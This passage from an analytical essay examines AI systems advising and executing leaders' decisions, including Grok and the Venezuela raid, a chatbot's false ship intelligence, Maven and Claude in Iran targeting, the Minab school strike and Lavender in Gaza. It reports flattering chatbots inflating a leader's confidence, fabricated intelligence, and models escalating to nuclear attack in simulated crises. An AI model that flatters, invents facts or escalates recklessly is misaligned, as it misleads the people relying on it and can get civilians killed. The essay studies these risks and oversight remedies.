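Applying the test to the Venezuela decision would require a record of the chatbot conversation. On 28 October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump to ask whether he had been taking advice from Grok. In the letter (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026), they complain that he consulted a chatbot but not Congress before he attacked Venezuela. They claim that every prompt he or his staff submitted to a chatbot as part of their official duties, and every answer, belongs to the United States and must be preserved.

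They base this claim on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers documents that the president and his staff create or receive in activities related to his official duties. A question about capturing a foreign head of state easily fits that description. Questions about Trump's legacy could be harder to classify, because the Act excludes purely private records.

The letter also requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, Raskin and Garcia wanted to know whether the White House logs staff conversations with chatbots, what stops staff from entering classified information, and whether suppliers can read the prompts or train new models on them. They also asked how Trump himself uses chatbots, including when outsiders such as Musk are present.

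The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that a White House official told Politico the administration preserves all records required by law. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because in April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that Trump need not comply with it. In May a federal judge, John Bates, ordered White House staff to follow the Act, but CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* notes that his order does not cover Trump or the vice-president.

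Bates saw a substantial risk that three kinds of record would be lost: those on personal devices, those that the president or vice-president creates, and those that the president throws away. Law & Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* quotes this part of his ruling. A question that Trump himself typed or dictated to Grok would be a record he created, and it might also be on a personal device or be thrown away. The administration appealed, and on 16 October three appeal judges pressed its lawyer on the limits of the president's authority over his papers (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*).

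No briefing appears to have become public by the start of December. The November elections may matter more than the deadline, because they gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. The party will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A week after the vote, the White House warned that the Democrats' planned investigations might amount to "blatant criminality", and Garcia answered that Trump seemed to have something to hide (KSL, *White House claims 'criminality' in Democratic oversight*). A committee might not need the White House's copy of the conversation, because xAI may hold one too. Conversations with commercial chatbots usually pass through the supplier's servers, although nobody has established that xAI kept a record of this one.

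### The Chinese ship

Raskin and Garcia also cite an intelligence error from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the error for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A report circulated across the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept it.

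According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the identification came from a chatbot that a special operations analyst had asked about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air by the time officials examined the underlying information and found the mistake. These details come from unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false", and the Pentagon did not comment.

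The test of real authority gives a clearer result here than for Venezuela. The military would have had no reason to board the ship without the wrong identification, so a chatbot's output briefly determined what armed forces did. The people who planned the boarding may not have known they were relying on a chatbot, because the second use of AI made its mistake look like ordinary intelligence work. A president who approved such an operation would have believed she was following her analysts. It is unclear whether this report reached Trump.

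Officials caught the error because someone rechecked the evidence, much as Kissinger did when he telephoned the Soviet ambassador in 1973. The check came late, and a faster operation might have left no time for it. A source told CNN that the error "almost started a war", but that claim depends on a guess about how China would have responded.

### A model built for the president

DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, argued in January 2026 that presidents should not use commercial chatbots for strategic advice, because the chatbots could leak data or carry malicious software. Trump had reportedly used one for such advice a month earlier, though the public did not yet know. DiNapoli proposed a purpose-built system, which he calls the Presidential Model. The president would use a single interface, the hub, connected to separate AI agents that each draw on their own classified and unclassified data.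 Developers could assign each agent a department, such as State, Defense or Treasury, or a task, such as briefings, legal analysis or red teaming (attacking a plan to find its weaknesses).

DiNapoli was responding to a proposal by another legal scholar, Alan Rozenshtein, who imagined a model that would learn the president's opinions and tell officials throughout the government what he would want. DiNapoli thinks the larger change would come from AI that carries information up to the president. He considers this inevitable, because company executives and the president's own staff already use AI, and a president who didn't would fall behind them. He cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives said that AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned, and 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them.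 The survey is weak evidence of what a president would do in a war, because SAP sells AI products to businesses and executives face no consequences for their answers.

DiNapoli prefers several agents to one partly for safety. If the briefing agent invented a fact about an enemy, the other agents might never see it, so the error would not spread to them. But the invented fact would still reach the president through the hub, and the red-team agent could not challenge a claim it had never seen. The hub would also have to choose which agents' findings to show first, much as the Tang commissioners chose which reports the emperor read. If developers built every agent on the same model, several agents could make the same mistake independently and appear to confirm one another.

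He also asks whether a president could replace cabinet members with AI agents, in practice if not formally, and whether those agents would then count as "Officers of the United States". The Constitution requires the president to nominate the principal officers and the Senate to confirm them. The legal answer might matter less than what the president does, because a president may ignore a confirmed secretary and rely on an AI system that holds no office.

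### AI systems with seats in government

Two governments have given AI systems official roles, at least in name. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The system would analyse decisions as ministers made them and offer technical advice, but the announcement gave it no vote.

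In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system, as a minister responsible for public procurement. A presidential decree gave Rama the responsibility for setting up and running this "virtual minister", so formal authority stayed with him.

Neither announcement is evidence of real authority. Ministers in the Emirates deliberate in private, so outsiders cannot compare what the ministers intended before the system's analysis with what they decided afterwards. A system with an official seat might have less influence than an informal one, because everyone in the room knows when it is giving advice and rivals can prepare a reply. The officials who planned to board the Chinese ship may not have known when they were getting advice from an AI system.

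### Whether leaders would be persuaded

An AI system that only advises a leader has to be persuasive to influence decisions. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political questions with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to fill answers with factual claims did the most to make the models persuasive, but also tended to make their claims less accurate. A leader in a hurry may trust such claims because a large number of specific facts can suggest that the adviser has done the work. But a president, unlike the participants, has a stake in being right and staff to check the claims.

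AI systems may not need to persuade people who have already decided to defer to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments, or act against their own values. They also noted when users treated the chatbot as an authority. Some called it "Master" or a guru and asked its permission for everyday decisions, and others repeatedly sent romantic messages exactly as it had written them.

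Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than about 1,500 of those in the study. Most problems arose in conversations about personal topics such as relationships, and few arose in technical ones. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and mostly could not see what users did afterwards. They do not treat deference as a problem if it leaves people with accurate beliefs and actions that fit their values.

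The three harms examined in the study correspond closely to what an adviser can do to a leader, though few presidents will call a chatbot "Master". A wrong forecast distorts her beliefs, a slanted description of the risks can change her judgment of what matters, and a draft order can commit her to something she would not have written. Trump reportedly talked to Grok about his presidency and his legacy, topics closer to the study's personal conversations than to its technical ones.

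### What models recommend in simulated crises

A persuasive AI adviser is more worrying because its advice may not be reliably cautious. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulated international crises. One model at a time played all eight countries for two simulated weeks, and each day every country chose from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even when the simulation began with no conflict, and some occasionally chose nuclear attack. The most violent choices came from a model that lacked the usual training to follow instructions safely.

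Newer models have since replaced all five, and they may behave differently. The models also played the role of governments, while an adviser has to convince a person who knows that real people would die. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) came closer to real decision-makers by giving 214 national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in the specific actions they chose, and these differences depended on which model the researchers used and how they set up the task.

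A government that buys one model instead of another may therefore be choosing how aggressive the advice it receives will be. Few leaders would realise this, because each model's advice would read equally well. An official could easily check for such differences by giving several models the same simulated crisis before a real one began.

### Whether a flatterer can have authority

A flattering chatbot has less real authority than a blunt adviser, as the comparison with Zhao Gao showed. If Trump wanted to seize Maduro and Grok agreed because it was designed to please, Grok reinforced his wishes but did not direct his decision.

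A flattering adviser could still change what a leader does if the leader mistook its agreement for independent evidence. Suppose a president thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a population will welcome a raid, and she will order it only if she reaches 75 percent. When the population would welcome the raid, an honest adviser and a flatterer both predict a welcome nine times out of ten. When it would resist, the honest adviser wrongly predicts a welcome two times out of ten, and a flatterer who has noticed what she wants does so eight times out of ten. A predicted welcome should therefore raise her estimate to about 87 percent if the adviser is honest, but only to about 63 percent if it is a flatterer. If she mistakes the flatterer for an honest adviser, she will be confident enough to order the raid.

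| Adviser | Predicts a welcome when it would happen | Predicts a welcome when it would not | Her probability after hearing "they will welcome it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| Flattering | 90% | 80% | 63% |

By Bayes' rule, the honest adviser's answer should raise her estimate from 60 to 87 percent, and the flatterer's to only 63 percent. If she mistakes the flatterer for an honest adviser, she will raise her estimate to 87 percent and order a raid that she should have refused. She chose the goal herself, but the flattery changed her decision by making her too confident.

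Advisers normally talk a leader out of most of her many passing wishes, but a flattering system would help more of them become orders. Such a system only partly meets the test of real authority. Her decision depended on its answer, since a prediction of resistance would have stopped the raid, but it was never likely to predict resistance. It influenced whether she acted but had hardly any influence over her aims. Anyone who could decide which of her wishes the system encouraged would have more influence, and the owner of Grok was in the room in December 2025.

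Users may also prefer this kind of adviser. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Developers often use such ratings in training. Even a model that Anthropic had trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated harmful ones higher. A president who chose an AI adviser by how useful it felt might likewise pick one that flatters.

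### What preserves a leader's judgment

Records, rival advisers and a duty to give reasons are the remedies most likely to work in a crisis, because a government can set them up before the crisis begins.

An investigator could learn more from records of a president's conversations with an AI system than from records of human advice, because the investigator could put the same question to the same version of the system again, change the wording, and see how far the answer depended on what the president seemed to want. This only works if someone keeps the version as well as the transcript, because companies replace their models every few months. DiNapoli suggests that Congress could refuse to fund a presidential model unless it preserves prompts, outputs and logs, though this condition would not cover a conversation on a visitor's phone.

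The Trump administration argues that keeping every record is a burden and could stop advisers from speaking honestly to the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The concern about honesty is serious for human advisers, who have careers to protect, but much weaker for a chatbot. A president might still ask a chatbot fewer awkward questions if he knew that historians would read them. That would be a loss, though perhaps a smaller one than never learning what he asked.

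Rival advisers help only if they can disagree. A leader can quickly ask the same chatbot to argue the other side, but the results may be weak. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate discussions between advisers, they found what they called a "farcical harmony". A second model from another company is better, and a person with separate sources is better still. In the Chinese ship case, a second chatbot that read the first one's report would probably have accepted it, since the report looked normal and the mistake was in the evidence behind it.

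American law already requires presidents to give some reasons for using war and emergency powers. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a written report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, with the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a report on why a threat justifies the president's measures. Neither law requires the president to disclose the source of any forecast behind the decision. Congress could require the president to name the prediction that mattered most, its source, and who checked it.

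An AI system could write those answers well too, so a written report is weaker evidence than it used to be that the leader understood the decision. Answering questions in person is harder to delegate. To defend an emergency order in parliament without notes, against opponents who have read the same intelligence, a prime minister must understand at least part of the decision.

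## AI systems that carry out a leader's orders

Advisers influence a decision before the leader makes it, while operators make further choices as they carry it out, because no order settles everything. On 28 February 2026 the United States, on President Trump's order, joined Israel in a war against Iran. People below him then had to choose which buildings and vehicles to hit, in what order and with which weapons. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek, O'Connor (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If Trump had spent an hour approving the first day's targets himself, he would have had less than 3.6 seconds for each.

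Some leaders have tried to make such choices themselves. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers picked many of the bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch on Tuesdays, which was possible only because the lists were short. Most leaders delegate, and whoever knows the details then has real authority over those details, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. In Iran, software did part of the work that staff officers used to do.

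A leader who delegates the choice of targets still affects how carefully staff check them, because she sets the pace. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report in which officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. With the same number of staff, ordering ten times as many strikes in a day leaves a tenth of the time for each. Checks can become less careful without anyone deciding that they should, and the leader may not realise that her order was the cause.

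### What the Maven Smart System does

The American military used the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir, to plan many of the strikes. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. The following account of how it works draws on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study.

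1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects in images, search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
4. Staff narrow the objects down to lawful targets and rank them.
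5. For each target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, using constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
6. The chain of command approves the request, and a user orders the strike from the same screen.
7. Staff use new images to assess the damage.

People therefore approve something at steps 3, 4 and 6, but each approval relies on the ones before it. The officer who orders the strike sees a confirmed target and a ranked list of aircraft, and has little reason to check again whether the target is labeled correctly.

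Claude, Anthropic's language model, is part of a layer that lets users question the data in ordinary English. Hours before the bombing began, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, but the military kept using it. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns over time and help analysts develop plans.

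Accounts of what Claude did in Iran differ. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source said that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, and that people still drove the targeting. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays reports from the Washington Post and the Guardian that the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Those reports mostly describe Maven, the larger system that Claude is part of, so both accounts could be right. Claude would have some influence over what analysts see even if it only summarised reports.

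Language models have also made Maven faster. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included them and 5,000 afterwards, according to the journalist Katrina Manson (GZERO Media, 2026). The number of people able to judge those targets did not rise with this capacity.

The best-known staffing figure comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that experts regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps did this in exercises, ranging from simulations to live fire at practice targets, so the comparison doesn't account for enemies who hide or civilians who get in the way. Much of the evidence also came from interviews with members of the corps and its contractors, who had helped to build the system.

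Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work without a break, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### How much time a reviewer has

No official has published how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so any estimate of the time they had depends on assumptions. If R people each work H hours a day, and k of them review each of that day's N targets, a review can last (R × H) / (N × k) hours on average. There were about 1,000 targets on the first day. For later days, Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, so 400 is a reasonable middle figure. It is also close to the overall average, since 13,000 targets in a month is about 430 a day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives the same total over 38 days, or about 340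 a day.

| Assumption | First day (1,000 targets) | Later days (400 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| One commander on duty at any time approves every target in turn | 1.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 reviewers work 12 hours each, two per target | 7 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 20 reviewers work 12 hours each, one per target | 14 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 2,000 reviewers work 12 hours each, one per target | 24 hours | 60 hours |

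These figures are upper limits on how much checking people could have done that day under each assumption. A commander with 86 seconds can confirm that the coordinates match the building in the picture, but cannot order a new satellite image or call someone who knows the town.

People may still have controlled the choice of targets, because much of the checking may have happened earlier. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes for the news site Semafor that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, that military lawyers scrutinise it, and that human reviewers check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 reviewers had two days for the first 1,000 targets, each target would get 29 minutes. The later Bloomberg report is less reassuring about the preparation. According to Zee News' account of it,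 *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven cut much of the staff's work on target lists from hours to minutes.

Speed could even improve judgment. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, an analyst with an hour would have the full hour to think instead of less than two minutes, about 33 times as much. If her superiors then gave her ten times as many targets, she would have only about three times as much time per target as before. A hundredfold cut in staff, like the one in the Georgetown study, would leave about a third as much as before, even with no extra targets. Cukor's percentages were probably rough, but they illustrate that the benefit depends on what commanders do with the time they save.

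### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites US officials, who said the strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor, who said the missiles hit the school an hour later. A resident who had spoken to four people with direct knowledge told Amnesty that staff began calling parents at about 10 a.m. to ask them to collect their children.

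Reported death tolls differ. Early reports from Iranian state media gave 165, according to The Decoder, and later ones gave 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In April the legal scholar Crootof (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, and in May Klare (2026) put it at over 170 in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

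Later counts are lower. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, and that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. O'Connor also gives 156 and 120. The lower figures are probably more accurate because they come with a breakdown of the victims. However, the prosecutor's categories, as Shalev lists them, add up to 155. Gulf News says nobody has produced a final count.

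Most of what the public knows about the cause of the strike comes from Bloomberg's interviews with current and former officials about an internal Pentagon inquiry, whose findings the Pentagon had not released by late November. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises the interviews, reports that builders had put up walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by about 2017. Satellite images from the next year showed a football field and bright paint. An American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which went on listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, people reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the entry.

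A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The State Department rejected the report. The administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, Zee News notes, but in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

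### The dispute over AI's role

In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had chosen the compound in advance as a fixed target, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving ones. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

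Both accounts trace the strike to an outdated entry, and neither presents evidence that Maven malfunctioned or picked the school by itself. CBS News could not verify whether the military used Claude in the strike. The accounts still disagree about a check of the data that nobody made. Staff apparently thought Maven made it, while Palantir's contracts left the quality of the data to the government. Mistakenly believing that software checks the data can do more harm than having no software, because people who know the data is unchecked may check it themselves.

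Whether Maven had real authority here depends on what would have happened without it. The database would still have listed the site as military, so planners might well have chosen it anyway, in which case Maven had almost no authority over the choice. But without Maven, planners could not have prepared so many targets for the first day, and they might have put the school on a later list or checked it more closely. The evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

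A strike in Syria in 2019 is a clearer case of software affecting who died. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance focused on his compound, but Maven's vision models detected a vehicle that human observers had missed on a nearby road. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm labourer named Barakat lost an arm and his two friends died. He said they were on their way home from work, but the military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The commander gave the order, but he would have had no vehicle to attack without the detection.

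### Machine-assisted targeting in Gaza

Lavender, a program Israel used in the war in Gaza, reportedly had more influence than Maven had in the case of the school in Minab. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew from checking a sample that about one in ten of the marks was wrong.

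Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly a week's work for five people. If the one-in-ten error rate held throughout, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and checking each person's sex would catch very few of these errors. The report does not show that the army attacked everyone on the list.

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites media investigations that found analysts did too little to corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because they were under pressure to approve them quickly. In GZERO Media's *How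 AI is being used in the Iran war*, analyst Scott Bade said that operators accepted the recommendations "pretty uncritically" after the army had run tests and accepted the margin of error.

The military described its rules and the officers described what they did, so both accounts can be true. The officers spoke anonymously and may not have been typical. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would show how common the practice was, but the military has not published them.

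In Gaza, if the officers are right, the software made the mistake and the reviewer had too little time to notice, so a careful check of Lavender's output might have saved people. In Minab, people had made the mistake years before, and faster planning led to a missile strike based on it. A careful check of Maven's output would not have saved the school if the reviewer had used the same database.

### Whether people still decide

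American officials maintain that commanders always make the final decision, and this claim has good support. In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, a person selects the target and orders the strike. Anthropic's terms require people to make any targeting decision, and Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process. Officials can also point to older mistakes. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan, in which misidentification caused half of all civilian harm.

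Critics reply that a person can approve every strike without having control over the strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence on a target. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough for control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Crootof, who blames the Pentagon and not the software for Minab, says that adding a person to the process solves nothing by itself because people defer to machines. She wants the military to redesign the whole process.

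Officials mostly describe formal authority, while critics are talking about real authority, so showing that a person pressed the button does little to answer the critics. The law does not require much more than that. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Brennan Center explains that a broad human decision about where and how to use a weapon may satisfy it.

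Feldstein's separate criticism concerns the president more than the officers. He thinks leaders came to treat the speed and number of strikes as progress towards victory. Cooper told the White House by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, but Iran was still fighting in November. American commanders had also run out of targets in Korea, long before AI, so targeting software did not create this habit. But it may have made it harder to see that a campaign was going badly, since the count of targets struck kept rising. An AI system that carries out a leader's order and also supplies the numbers she uses to judge it is acting as an adviser too.

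### Measuring whether approval is real

An obvious measure is how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations, but no military appears to have published this. The nearest figure for Iran comes from the retired admiral Mark Montgomery, who told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. Aviv Kochavi, Israel's former military chief, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza and that the army had attacked half of them. Neither figure is a rejection rate, because a commander may leave a target alone for lack of aircraft.

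Even an accurate rejection rate would be hard to interpret without the system's error rate. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, the rejection rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that reviewers catch. A low rate could therefore mean that the system makes few errors or that reviewers miss most of them.

| | Recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones that reviewers catch | Rejection rate | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 |
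|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Inaccurate system, careless reviewers | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 95 |

According to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven was about 60 percent accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. If Maven's accuracy were still about 60 percent, and that meant four in ten labels were wrong, careful analysts would reject hundreds of labels in every thousand. Maven has changed substantially since then, and its current accuracy is not public.

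Planting known errors can show how often reviewers catch mistakes. At airports, software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors record how many the luggage screeners spot. A military could plant false targets, such as a hospital listed as a barracks, in exercises run at the pace of a real campaign and report the share that reviewers caught. Planting them in a live operation would be too dangerous, because some reviewers can be expected to approve them.

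Time per decision is easier to record, since software like Maven can log when a reviewer opens a file and when she approves it. Variation in that time matters more than the average. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a missile launcher in the desert and 20 minutes on a building in a town is probably exercising judgment, while one who spends 20 seconds on both probably isn't. The software could also log whether she opened the original images or only the summary. But if commanders set a minimum time, reviewers can meet it by waiting, so auditors would learn more from logs that aren't used to set requirements for reviewers.

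Both measures could have looked excellent in Minab. An officer who spent an hour on the file would have seen a Revolutionary Guard facility in the database. The officer would also have seen satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report relayed by Free Press Journal. To catch the mistake, a reviewer needed a source that did not depend on the database, such as a recent image, the analyst's note from 2019 or a list of local schools. A useful statistic would therefore be the share of approved targets that someone had checked against at least one recent, independent source.

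After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for signs that should disqualify a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies. The tools may well catch mistakes that tired reviewers miss, but they will miss others if they search only the records that misled the reviewers. Staff who trust the tools may also look at even less of the intelligence themselves, as some apparently did before Minab.

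Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer after a strike, because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI tools cannot know if they help. Shabibi tried to assess Maven's early use in Somalia from outside the military and found no evidence that it had reduced harm, though which strikes used Maven remains secret. The Pentagon once had people to do checks both before and after strikes. After 2022 it hired about 166 staff to reduce civilian harm, according to Crootof, and under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it eliminated the positions. Officials told Bloomberg that no one from the remaining civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

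## When a leader cannot do without the system

A leader can easily remove an AI system only if the government can manage without it. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, hours before the start of the war with Iran, in which the military would rely on it. Several civilian agencies dropped it within days, but the military took more than seven months to do so.

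A system is indispensable to a leader when removing it would harm her more than keeping it, even though she wants it gone. Both harms depend on when she acts. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping a system she distrusts does a leader 1 unit of harm a month through risk and embarrassment, and that removing it today would cause 20 units of harm through disruption. If her staff start preparing a substitute now, the longer they have, the less disruption removal will cause.

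| Date of removal | Cost of keeping it until then | Cost of disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After 3 months | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| After 6 months | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| After 12 months | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Her best choice is to remove the system after six months. But if nobody prepares a replacement, the disruption is a loss of 20 whenever she removes it, and a leader with a year left in office would rather keep the system, at a loss of 12. How long the system stays indispensable therefore depends largely on whether anyone works on a replacement.

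Indispensability matters because a leader who discovers that an AI system gives slanted advice can fix the problem only if she can remove or change the system. Being indispensable does not in itself give a system authority, since governments also depend on the power grid, which has no authority over policy.

### What makes removal expensive

The Pentagon's most obvious difficulty was that it had approved no substitute for Claude. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model it allowed in classified settings, as Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*. Even if a rival model was on sale to the public, an officer could not use it on a network where it was not approved. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), Joe Saunders, who runs a government security contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could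 take 12 to 18 months. This proved too pessimistic for the models themselves, since the Pentagon cleared seven more suppliers about two months after Trump's order.

Staff had also built their work around one product. Two people familiar with Maven told Military Times that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Switching to a new model means testing such workflows again and possibly rewriting them. Data cause the same problem if only one supplier's software can read their format.

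Training and habit also make an AI system harder to give up. One contractor said that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some staff went back to searching large datasets in Microsoft Excel, so they could still do the work by hand, though more slowly. Future staff may not be able to. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, a US official describes refusing to look at any work that the team has not put through AI at least once, to force people to learn. After a few years, people who joined such a team may never have done the job without AI.

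Replacing a system is harder during a military operation, because the people who could install and test a substitute are busy and a mistake could kill people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not want troops "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Civilian agencies had fewer of these problems. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Three days after Trump's order, the health department told staff to find out what depended on Claude, which the department would ideally have known beforehand.

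### How the dispute developed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Military users had looser terms than the public, but those terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

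In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

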